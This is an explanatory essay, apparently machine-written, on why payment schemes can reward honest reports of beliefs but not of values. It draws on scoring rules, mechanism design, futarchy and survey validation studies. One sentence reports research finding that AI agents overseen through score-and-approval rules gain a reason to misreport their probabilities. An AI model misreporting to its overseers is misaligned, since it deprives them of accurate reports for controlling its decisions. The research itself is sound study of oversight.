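# Why no proper scoring rule exists for values, and what could replace one

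## What is a proper scoring rule, and what would one for values have to do?

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a probability forecast against what then happens. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe. The idea began in meteorology around 1950. Economists now pay participants in experiments under such rules to find out what they expect, and forecasting websites use the rules to score their members.

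The standard example is a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. The next day it either rains or stays dry, so her employer can pay her by results. A government or an AI company might instead ask a citizen how cautious an AI system should be, for example whether a chatbot should refuse medical questions it might get wrong. The answer may matter much more than tomorrow's rain, and the citizen may have reasons to distort it, but no later event will show whether it was correct.

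### Beliefs, values, preferences and utilities

A belief is how likely a person thinks something is, and anyone can check it if the truth later becomes known. A value is what a person cares about and how much, including how they think other people or AI systems should act. A preference is a ranking of particular options that results from both values and beliefs. A utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an option.

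Ana and Ben, two hypothetical users, both want a medical chatbot to refuse questions about drug doses rather than answer them. On their shared scale, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a harmful one has a utility of 0. Ana gives a refusal a utility of 0.75 and thinks that 30% of answers would be harmful, so answering has an expected utility of 0.7 for her. Ben thinks that only 5% of answers would be harmful, which gives answering an expected utility of 0.95, but he minds the harm so much that he gives a refusal 0.96. They have the same preference but different beliefs and different values. If a trial then finds that 5% of answers are harmful, and both accept the finding, Ana will prefer answering and Ben will still prefer refusal. The trial is evidence about how often answers are harmful, but not about whether 0.75 or 0.96 is the right utility for a refusal.

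Utilities are fixed only up to the choice of zero and unit. Ana's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 describe the same wants as 20, 95 and 120, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

Experimenters often have to separate a person's values from their beliefs. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, gives the example of ultimatum bargaining, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. A player may make a generous offer out of altruism, or because they expect the other player to reject a low one. The experimenter can't tell which from the offer alone, so they pay the player for an accurate forecast of the other's behaviour and use that forecast to help estimate how much of the generosity was altruism.

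### The Brier rule

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters graded under an arbitrary system could end up "hedging" or "playing the system". It is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the grade than to predict the weather. He wanted a grading system that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system.

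For a yes/no event the rule is short. Let r be the probability that the forecaster reports, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Her loss is (r − x)². If her actual belief is p, the loss she expects is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplied out, this is r² − 2pr + p, which is the same as

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, p(1 − p), comes from her uncertainty about the outcome and does not depend on her report r. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when she reports her belief p and positive otherwise. Misreporting therefore raises her expected penalty by the square of the difference between her report and her belief.

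With a belief of 0.7, the numbers come out like this:

| Report | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 (exaggerated) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Exaggerating improves her score on rainy days, which she thinks are more likely, but worsens it so much on dry days that she expects to lose 0.04 overall, which is the square of 0.2.

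A more obvious rule, without the squaring, would pay her r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, she would expect 0.58 from reporting honestly and 0.70 from reporting that rain is certain, so she would do better to exaggerate. Healy (2026) uses this linear rule as the standard example of an improper rule in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on eliciting beliefs.

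Brier's version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses that version too, and under it the exaggeration above worsens the expected score by 0.08. In Brier's example of ten real rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

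Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the current general definition. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Strictness matters because a flat fee is also proper. Someone paid the same for any answer loses nothing by being honest, but gains nothing either. The Brier rule and the logarithmic rule are both well-known strictly proper rules. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Of the large forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier rule and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

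A strictly proper rule gives the forecaster a reason to state her belief, the p in the formula, even if that belief is mistaken. The accuracy of her beliefs affects only how well she scores over time.

### What the rule relies on

Healy describes a scoring rule as a menu of bets. If the rule pays a dollar minus the Brier loss, reporting a 0.7 chance of rain means choosing the bet that pays 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it does not, while reporting 0.9 means choosing the bet that pays 99 cents and 19 cents. The choice reveals the belief because people with different beliefs prefer different bets.

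A scoring rule can score a belief only once someone can check it against an outcome. Schlag and colleagues note that household surveys about people's expectations typically cannot pay for accuracy, because nobody can verify the beliefs straight away. Scoring a belief about the climate in 2150 would also require a long wait, but the citizen's view on caution has no outcome to wait for.

The forecaster must also have no influence on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy and works out what happens without it. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid wave exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast of 0.8 then leads to few infections and a forecast of 0.2 leads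 to many, so no forecast is correct. Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may get a better score by giving a different one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that once predictions affect outcomes, the report with the highest expected score generally does not match what the forecaster believes. For yes/no events on which the prediction has only limited influence, scoring rules can be designed to make the mismatch as small as one likes, but the paper proves that this is impossible for more than two outcomes.

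Finally, the forecaster must want the reward equally whichever way the event turns out. This condition can fail in several ways, of which risk aversion is the mildest. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and faces a Brier rule scaled to 100. The honest report pays 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 for certain, and an analyst who dislikes risk enough will choose that instead. A known repair is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money, because anyone who wants the prize will want the best chance of winning it.

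That repair doesn't help if the prize is worth more to the person in one case than in the other. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that every scoring rule, including those that pay in chances, needs the value of the reward to be independent of the event. A farmer whose crop fails in a dry year needs money more that year, and so has a reason to overstate the chance of drought to be paid more if it comes. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, call the requirement that rules this out the no-stakes condition, meaning that the expert must have no other stake in the event. By their analysis, the distortion disappears if an extra dollar is worth the same to the farmer whether rich or poor, but few people would say that is true of them.

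A forecaster can also have a stake in how the forecast is used. In an example from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), a mayor consults a weather forecaster about where to hold a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the owner of a banquet hall that would like to host it. The paper constructs scoring rules that restore the incentive to be honest in such cases, but they require scoring the forecast against the actual weather. The citizen asked about caution also cares how the answers will be used, and there is no outcome to score those answers against. Nor would it help to look for a disinterested citizen, as one might look for a disinterested forecaster, because someone with no stake in how AI systems behave would have no values on the matter to report.

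### Mechanisms and what honesty means in them

A scoring rule is a kind of mechanism, which is any rule that turns people's reports into a decision, payments, or both. Elections and auctions are also mechanisms. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is in each person's interest. Schlag and colleagues remark that the first incentive compatible scoring rules appeared about two decades before economists began to work on mechanism design.

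When several people report, each person's best report may depend on what the others say. A mechanism is strategyproof if no one can do better by lying, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can never help the one you prefer. A truthful equilibrium is a weaker guarantee. It requires only that honesty be each person's best response when the others are honest. Suppose an investigator pays two witnesses only if their accounts agree. If each expects the other to tell the truth and to have seen the same thing, each does best by telling the truth. But if each expects the other to say "I saw nothing", each does best by saying that too, whatever they saw.

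Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards the responses that human raters prefer. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the raters will choose. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. The raters supply preferences in the sense defined above, which already mix beliefs and values. A rater may choose a response because she thinks it is true or because she thinks a chatbot ought to talk that way.

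Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, put scoring rules and mechanisms into one model, which we can use to state what a scoring rule for values would have to do. A person has private information t and reports t′, which may differ from t. Her reward, as she sees it, depends on both and is written A(t′, t). The arrangement is truthful if A(t′, t) is never greater than A(t, t), and strictly truthful if it is always smaller when t′ differs from t.

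The true t therefore has to affect what the reward is worth to the person reporting. In a scoring rule, t is a belief, and it determines how likely the forecaster thinks each payment is. In an auction, t is what the goods are worth to the bidder, and it matters because the bidder may win them. A scoring rule for values would need t to have a similar effect, so that a person who values caution highly and a person who values it little would see the same menu of rewards differently and each find the honest report best. Money payments that depend only on the report and on outside events do not have this effect, though this needs a proof.

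### Lying, not bothering, and having no settled view

Even a rule that met this requirement would deal with only one of the ways a report of values can go wrong. Suppose a respondent marks 5 on a ten-point scale of how cautious an AI system should be. She may be lying, because she holds a different view and has a reason to hide it. She may be able to form a view but not have made the effort. Or she may have no settled view, so that she would have marked 3 or 8 if the question had been worded differently or asked on another day. The answer looks the same on the form in all three cases, but each case needs a different remedy.

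Research on forecasting distinguishes rewarding honesty from rewarding effort. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, and studying the radar would move her to either 70% or 30%. Her expected Brier loss is 0.25 without the radar and 0.21 with it. With a dollar at stake, the radar is worth four cents to her, and if studying it is more trouble than that, she will report 50%, which is honest but of little use. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper rule with capped payments that gives the strongest reason to make the effort, and find that the quadratic (Brier) rule can fall far short of it. In the radar example, paying the full dollar if the side she calls likelier comes true, and nothing otherwise, raises the radar's value to 20 cents, but her report then reveals only which side she favours. Answering questions about values can also take effort,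 such as reading the background material or thinking through a hard case, and a respondent on a flat fee has no financial reason to make it.

A person may also have no settled view, and more effort or honesty may not produce one. Brier pointed out that under his score, a forecaster with no skill does best to report the long-run frequency of rain for that place and season. A person who has never considered how cautious a machine should be has no such frequency to report. If she makes up an answer on the spot, it is hard to say what an honest report from her would have been.

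## Why can no payment check a report of values?

Suppose the trial of the medical chatbot has convinced both Ana and Ben that 5% of its answers about drug doses are harmful. They also agree about every other public event, and they want money equally. They differ only in the value they place on a refusal, which is 0.75 for Ana and 0.96 for Ben. The company behind the chatbot wants to know both numbers and offers to pay for honest answers.

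### Two people and one menu

The company may use any formula it likes, as long as the payment depends only on the number a person reports and on events that everyone can later observe, such as the result of another trial or of an election. Write S(r, e) for the payment for report r when event e occurs, p(e) for the probability that Ana and Ben both give to e, and u for the utility they both get from money. The report r is then worth

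Σ p(e) · u(S(r, e))

to either of them. What a refusal is worth to the person reporting appears nowhere in this sum. Ana and Ben face the same menu with the same probabilities and the same wish for money, so they rank the possible reports identically.

A strictly proper rule would have to make 0.75 the better report for Ana and 0.96 the better report for Ben. But each report is worth the same to both of them, so 0.75 would have to be worth both more and less than 0.96. No formula can do this, whatever event it uses and however large the payments are.

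Suppose the company pays a dollar minus the squared distance between a person's report and the average answer in next year's national survey. If Ana and Ben both expect that average to be 0.85, both will report 0.85. The company will then have two forecasts of the survey but still won't know what either of them thinks a refusal is worth.

The company could settle for a rule under which lying never has a higher expected payment than honesty. If people with either value might hold any belief about the event, reports of 0.75 and 0.96 must then have the same expected payment under every belief, which is possible only if they earn the same payment in every event. The payment may vary with the event but not with the report, so it gives no more incentive to be honest than a flat fee would. Such a rule is proper but not strictly proper.

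### What the argument assumes

This argument assumes that Ana and Ben do not care what the company does with their answers. If the company will use the answers to set the chatbot's behaviour, Ana's values affect which answer she would rather give. *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) applies this to surveys that ask whether people would pay for a public good. In a binding yes/no vote, honesty is the best strategy, provided that everyone has to pay if the proposal passes and that the vote affects nothing else. The same holds if the vote is only advisory, or if there is only a small chance that anyone will act on it. If that chance is zero, "any response is as good as any other". Caring about the outcome can also give people a reason to misreport. For example, if the company averages numerical answers, Ana may report a more extreme number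 than she believes in to pull the average her way.

A stake in a decision can also distort reports of beliefs. In *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, Cowgill (2026) considers a manufacturer that asks a division manager how likely high demand is, in order to decide whether to expand its factory. Expansion might bring her a larger budget and more staff, and only she knows how much she wants them. The firm can score her forecast because demand later becomes public. Cowgill proves that if, for every belief she might hold about demand, her desire for these benefits could have two different strengths, then a mechanism that collects just her forecast can keep her honest only if the decision does not depend on it. This is true no matter how close the two strengths are.

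Suppose one manager values expansion at 0.5 and another values it at 0.6. If they hold the same belief and report it honestly, they face the same payments and the same probability x of expansion, so the second manager's expected payoff is higher by 0.1x. As their shared belief rises, each manager's expected payoff under an honest mechanism changes at a rate equal to the payment for high demand minus the payment for low demand, which is the same for both. The difference between their payoffs, 0.1x, is therefore the same at every belief, and so is x.

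If the firm asks about her wish as well as her forecast, its decision can respond to her answers, because the expansion itself becomes part of her reward. The firm may have to pay extra to keep both answers honest. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) finds a related conflict in the oversight of AI agents, where an agent's probability report earns a score and can also trigger approval of a decision. Whenever an overseer could sort the agents perfectly, the approval rule that does the most good also gives them a reason to misreport.

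The two-person argument also assumes that people's values reveal nothing about their beliefs. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) shows why this assumption matters. Two people must decide whether to fund a public good. Each values it at either 0 or 1 and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's value matches their own. Suppose each chooses between two tickets. The "low" ticket pays $10 if the other person has a low value and costs $20 if the other has a high one. The "high" ticket does the reverse. Someone with a low value expects to break even on the low ticket and lose $10 on the high one. The opposite is true for someone with a high value, so each person's choice reveals their value.

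*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) sets out the general condition for such bets, which goes back to Crémer and McLean's work in the 1980s. If there are finitely many types of person, and no type's beliefs are a mixture of other types' beliefs, a designer can write a bet for each type on which that type expects to break even and every other type expects to lose money. Raising the stakes then makes the wrong bet as unattractive as the designer likes.

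Neeman then adds a type of person who values the good at 0 but has the beliefs of someone who values it at 1. No bet can separate this person from those who value it at 1, for the same reason no bet can separate Ana from Ben. Free riding then returns, and as the group grows, the probability that it voluntarily funds the good falls to zero.

Views about AI probably lie somewhere between Neeman's two cases. People who favour caution are likely to expect more harm, and perhaps more agreement from others, so their bets would carry some information about their values. Peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, relies on links of this kind. But a company that inferred values from bets would be wrong about anyone whose beliefs were unusual for their values, such as Ana, who now has exactly Ben's beliefs.

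The assumption that Ana and Ben want money equally matters less. If Ben were poorer or disliked risk more, he might choose different bets. The company would learn about his finances or his attitude to risk from those bets, but it still wouldn't learn that he values a refusal at 0.96.

### How beliefs and values enter a score

The model Frongillo and Kash use for both scoring rules and mechanisms shows why beliefs and values differ here. Besides truthfulness, the model requires the reward A(t′, t) for reporting t′ to be affine in the true type t. When the type is a single number, the reward for any given report is a straight-line function of the true type.

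A person of type t picks the report whose line is highest at t. If honesty is always best, the honest payoff G(t) = A(t, t) runs along the upper edge of all these lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, which means that its slope can rise but never fall. Frongillo and Kash prove the converse too. A score is truthful exactly when there is a convex function G for which

A(t′, t) = G(t′) + d(t′) · (t − t′),

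where d(t′) is the slope of G at t′. (At a kink, any slope that keeps the line from rising above G will do.) Each report therefore gives the person the line that touches G at the type she reports. If G has no straight stretches, honesty is strictly best.

Under the rule that pays a dollar minus the Brier loss, a forecaster who reports a probability r of rain and believes p expects to receive 1 − r² + (2r − 1)p dollars. A report of 0.7 gives the line 0.51 + 0.4p, which runs from the 51 cents she gets if it stays dry to the 91 cents she gets if it rains. Its slope, 0.4, is the difference between the two payments. Her belief enters through the expectation, as the weight she puts on each payment. The rule can give each report a different slope by varying the gap between the payments.

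With values, the type t is a list of what each outcome is worth to the person. If a mechanism brings about outcome o and charges her c, she gets t(o) − c. This is affine in t as well, but the slope now depends on what the mechanism delivers. Suppose a user would pay t dollars, somewhere between 0 and 1, for a stricter version of the chatbot. The company asks for this figure, gives her the stricter version with a probability equal to her report r, and charges her r²/2 dollars. She expects

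tr − r²/2 = t²/2 − (r − t)²/2,

which is highest when r equals t. A misreport costs her half the square of the error, much as under the Brier rule.

If the company instead gives her the same version whatever she reports, every line has the same slope. If two lines are parallel, either they coincide or one is higher everywhere. So either all reports are equally good, or some are better than others no matter what a person's values are. This is the two-person argument in geometric form.

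The claim that no proper scoring rule exists for values is therefore true of rules that pay based only on a report and public events, as long as people with the same beliefs can have different values, but it is false if "scoring rule" means any scheme that makes honest reports strictly best. The charge of r²/2 works because the user may receive the thing she is asked to value, and lotteries over the options can reward honest reports of utility without using money. Such schemes are much harder to design for the citizen who has a view on how all AI systems should behave, because every respondent has to live with the same outcome.

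Some mechanisms collect beliefs and values together. Frongillo and Kash discuss a daily-deals website that must choose which business's offer to promote. Each business knows what the promotion is worth to it and forecasts how many customers would take up the offer. The winner receives the promotion and a payment set by scoring its forecast against the actual number of customers. Its total reward is v(o) + E[s], where v(o) is the value of the promotion and E[s] is the expected score. The site can check the forecast against the customer count, but it learns the value only because the business stands to get the promotion.

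*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) treats this combination more generally, with online advertising as one example. It shows that a mechanism using only the advertisers' reports can fail to reach the efficient result, and that basing payments on later data as well, such as how often users click, can fix this. It applies the same approach to companies that compete to influence what a language model writes. Clicks can be used to check what advertisers know about users, but an advertiser's value for each click can still be learned only from what it is willing to pay for the slot.

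### The mirror problem with beliefs

Beliefs also become impossible to check if the worth of money depends on the event. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and a dollar would be worth 81 times as much to her if he did, because they could spend it together. If a quadratic scoring rule pays her in money, she does best to weight each event by its probability times the worth of a dollar in that event. The weights are 0.1 × 81 = 8.1 for recovery and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for continued paralysis, so her best report for the chance of recovery is 8.1 out of 9, or 90%.

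Another woman might really believe that the chance is 90% and value a dollar equally in both cases. The two would accept and refuse exactly the same bets, so no rule made of bets can make honesty strictly best for both. Multiplying the probability of an event by any factor and dividing the worth of money in that event by the same factor changes no choices, because choices between bets depend only on the product of the two. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice under uncertainty is the standard way of inferring beliefs from bets, conceded in letters to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious".

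Tsakas proposes to get round this problem with bets on a related event in which the woman has no stake. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial in which he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and neither of them knows which. Once she knows whether he recovered, she doesn't care which he took. An experimenter can therefore use an ordinary scoring rule to ask how likely she thinks it is that he took the placebo if he recovers, and if he does not. Say her answers are 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he does not. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to the known 50%, so she must give him a 20% chance of recovery overall. A quarter of that 20% is a 5% chance that he takes the placebo and recovers. Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she must believe he has a 10% chance of recovering without the drug.

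*Identification of misreported beliefs*, an earlier paper by Tsakas, describes a simpler test that reveals only the direction of a misreport. An experimenter asks a Democrat for the probability that the Democratic candidate will win, and rewards accuracy with a higher chance of winning a prize. She then chooses between two coin tosses. The first gives either both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or neither. The second always gives exactly one of them. If the prize is worth more to her when her side wins, she will choose the first toss, because the donation makes a Democratic victory more likely. In that case, her earlier report was too high.

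Both methods must assume that the person does not care about some particular fact, such as which pill her husband took, and the trial method also needs someone to reveal which pill it was. Once the experimenter knows the woman's belief, her bets also show that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he stays paralysed. Tsakas uses such figures to define preferring one event to another, but they seem a doubtful measure of what she values. If she expected large bills for her husband's care, she might have more use for a dollar if he stayed paralysed, however much she wanted him to recover.

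### Values that nobody can check and values that do not exist

Ana's 0.75 may still be a fact about what she values, just as real as the forecaster's 70%. But unlike the forecaster's belief, it does not affect which bet she prefers.

Facts that nobody can check are a problem for scoring rules in other areas too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which discusses how to train AI systems to answer honestly, notes that a proper scoring rule needs the true outcome as an input. If someone tossed a coin in 1500 and nobody recorded the result, the coin still landed heads or tails, but no one can pay forecasters based on how it landed.

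A respondent with no settled view, by contrast, may have no fact to report. Carson and colleagues raise a version of this doubt in a footnote, where they say it is not clear that telling the truth is always a well-defined concept in surveys that cannot influence anything. They deal with this by treating the answers people give in a binding vote as the truth. This is practical, but it defines an honest answer as the one people give in the vote, so nobody could use the definition to find out whether the vote itself distorts what people value.

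Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Even if it is correct, no one can observe a moral fact and use it to settle a payment. If there is a correct level of caution for a medical chatbot, a company could in principle score people against it, but the company has no way to observe that level. Paying people according to the verdict of a panel of philosophers would only reward them for predicting its verdict.

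Even an infallible source of moral truth would not reveal what people value. If Ana knew that the company would pay her based on how well her report matched the source's answer, she would do best to report the answer she expected. Someone who expected the same answer but cared nothing about morality would make the same report. The company would have a proper scoring rule for beliefs about morality, which might be very useful, but it would still not know how much Ana or anyone else cares about morality.

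### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

If payments can reward honest beliefs but not honest values, an institution might collect the two separately. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a form of government in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000). In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as a system for combining values and information. He would change only how it handles information.

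In the system Hanson describes in *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and later oversee its measurement. The measure might start from GDP and add things like health, leisure, inequality and the environment. When someone proposes a policy, speculators bet on what the measure will be if the government adopts the policy and if it does not. Bets on the option the government doesn't choose are called off. If market prices clearly imply that welfare would be higher with the policy, the policy becomes law.

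Hanson argues that betting markets combine information well because people who know little either stay out or lose their money. His examples include orange juice futures, which improved on government weather forecasts, and markets at Hewlett-Packard, which beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales. He intends the system to be ideologically neutral, so that it could lead to extreme socialism or to a minimal state, depending on what voters say they want and what speculators think would achieve it.

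A similar division appears in AI research. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a system that uses about 40 comparisons per person to learn how people value different transplant outcomes, then searches for the allocation policy that best serves those values. The policy it found achieved 95% of the utility that perfect hindsight would allow, compared with 66% for the current US policy. These percentages measure how well each policy serves the values people stated, not whether people stated them honestly.

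Some theoretical work on artificial agents applies the division within a single agent, which it treats as a coalition of parts with different beliefs and goals. The parts would bet in a prediction market on what the agent will observe, and bid in auctions for control of its actions. They would vote on its goals, because there is no ground truth about values that could settle a bet. One suggested voting system picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. But if the parts can bargain, they have a reason to start from extreme positions to win concessions.

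Futarchy has a comparable weakness in how it defines welfare. Suppose some representatives want a tariff that would benefit factories in their districts. They could propose it and let speculators estimate its effects on income and health, or they could get the share of goods made at home added to the welfare measure with a large weight. Speculators might then correctly estimate that the tariff would raise measured welfare, and it would become law even if it made people poorer and no healthier. The speculators would have been honest, because their job is to forecast the measure, not to judge whether it is a good one.

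Other representatives might support the same addition because they value domestic industry for its own sake, or because they believe it makes communities happier. Those with the latter reason have put a belief into the measure, where no speculator can profit from showing that it is wrong. A measure limited to broad ends, such as health and income, would leave less room for this. But it would also leave out anything else that voters care about for its own sake, which may well include some policies, such as a ban on torture. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that futarchy would succeed, because he does not think values and beliefs can be separated so easily.

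## What do plain questions about values capture when nothing rewards honesty?

The simplest way to learn what people value is to ask them, paying everyone the same amount or nothing. Pollsters do this, as do AI developers when they survey the public. A scheme that rewards honesty is worth its extra cost only if it gets better answers than plain questions do. Economists and political scientists have tested plain questions by comparing what people say in surveys with what they do when the choice is real.

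### What people say they would pay

In many of these tests, researchers ask people how much they would pay for something, such as a vaccine or a new park, and compare the answers with what people actually pay. The stated amounts are usually higher, and economists call the excess hypothetical bias.

Estimates of the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay vary widely. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Saghera and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 papers with 159 comparisons of the two amounts. Where the papers compared averages, the stated amount was typically 3.2 times the actual one, but the ratio ranged from 0.7 to 11.8. A pooled estimate, which gives more precise studies more weight, was 1.79. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which used 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate by a factor of two. The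 gap seems smaller for ordinary shopping. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average gap of 21% across 77 studies, with a larger gap for expensive products.

With so much variation, researchers can't correct stated amounts by dividing them all by the same number. Kanya and colleagues also warn that the surveys and the real payments often differed in other ways, which may account for part of the gap.

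In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) object to the whole idea of hypothetical bias. Suppose a charity asks residents what they would give towards a new park. Naming a large sum makes the charity more likely to go ahead and commits nobody to paying. When the charity later collects the money, each resident can leave it to the others to pay. The survey answers are then too high and the real contributions too low, so the difference between them exaggerates the error in the survey. Similarly, a customer who says she would buy a new product makes it more likely to reach the shops, where she can still decide against it.

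Carson and Groves point out that surveys do better without these incentives. Polls taken shortly before elections predict the results well. Survey estimates of how much people value public goods are, if anything, slightly lower on average than estimates inferred from behaviour, such as the prices people pay for houses.

### When respondents think their answers matter

Carson and Groves call a survey question consequential if respondents believe that their answers might influence a decision they care about. In a yes/no vote that meets the conditions described earlier, even a small chance of influence makes honesty the best strategy. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) tested this in a field experiment in which people voted on whether to provide a public good, and the results were consistent with the theory.

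With other kinds of question, the same belief can be a reason to misreport. For example, a company might ask users to choose among three policies for its medical chatbot and promise to adopt the most popular. One user would most like the chatbot to refuse all questions about drug doses. Her second choice is the current policy of refusing some of them, and her last choice is answering them all. If she expects few others to vote for her first choice, she will do better to vote for the current policy, because that helps to defeat the option she likes least. She would have no reason to do this if she thought the company would ignore the survey.

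The company could avoid this problem by asking a single yes/no question, but the answer would show only whether the user prefers one proposal to the current policy, not by how much. To learn more, the company would have to put different proposals to different users, which takes a large sample.

Some researchers try to reduce overstatement by warning respondents that people say yes more often in surveys than in real votes. Carson and Groves reply that such a warning can change which answer serves the respondent best. It might convince the chatbot user that refusing everything has even less support than she thought, so she would vote for the current policy. The company would then see less support for refusal and might wrongly conclude that its respondents had become more honest.

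### Answers people are embarrassed to give

Respondents may also lie because they care what the interviewer thinks of them, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Someone who thinks a public chatbot should serve citizens before immigrants may not want to admit it.

Randomised response, a technique Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects such people by making their answers ambiguous. In one version, each respondent tosses a coin where the interviewer can't see it. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 30% of people hold the embarrassing view, about 65% will say "yes" (the half who got heads, plus 30% of the other half). The researcher can work backwards from 65% to 30%, but can't tell which of the people who said "yes" hold the view, and fewer than half of them do.

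A list experiment hides individual answers in a different way. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with the embarrassing statement added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with that statement.

The protection makes the results less precise. In the coin example, the researcher needs more than four times as many respondents to estimate the 30% as precisely as with direct, truthful answers. These techniques also don't stop people from trying to influence the result. Someone who wants the survey to show little support for a view can say "no" whatever the coin shows.

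### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided by referendum whether to give foreign residents citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, then accepted or rejected them in a secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) checks survey answers against these votes. People have good reason to hide their views on this subject, since the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin.

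In 2014 the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and showed them invented applicants. They randomly varied the details that had appeared on the leaflets: sex, country of origin, age, education, years in Switzerland, language skills and integration. They then compared 21 effects in the survey and in the real votes, such as how much more often people rejected a Turkish applicant than a similar Dutch one. In the real votes, the rejection rate was 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar Dutch applicants.

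The researchers assigned each respondent at random to one of five formats. In four of them, respondents could accept or reject each applicant separately:

| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants described in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
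| One applicant described in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |

The side-by-side table reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflets, yet it showed no clear penalty for any origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think the main reason is effort. Respondents who saw two applicants at a time spent about 60% longer on the task, and fewer of them accepted everyone. A better question can therefore get people to put in more effort without paying them.

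Accuracy also depended on who the respondents were. In the fifth format, respondents had to choose between two applicants, and the average error was 4 points. When the researchers gave the same task to students and staff at a university in Zurich, the average error rose to 7 points and the largest to 28. This group showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants.

Even the best format predicted that voters would reject only 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%. Some respondents may have hidden their hostility, and others may have clicked "accept" to get through the survey. A similar survey about chatbots might therefore show how much more caution people want for children than for adults, but not how much caution they want overall.

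Nobody's citizenship depended on the survey, so respondents had little to gain from honesty or lying. Carson and Groves's theory makes no prediction in such a case, but the answers still followed the real votes closely in most respects. This suggests that many people tell the truth when they have no reason to lie. They might behave differently if their answers affected something they wanted.

### Answers without a settled view

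Swiss voters were familiar with immigration as an issue because political parties had campaigned on it for years, but few people have spent as long thinking about how a chatbot should behave. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on two older lines of research to argue that many of the ratings used to train AI systems may not express any real preference.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion on these issues but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

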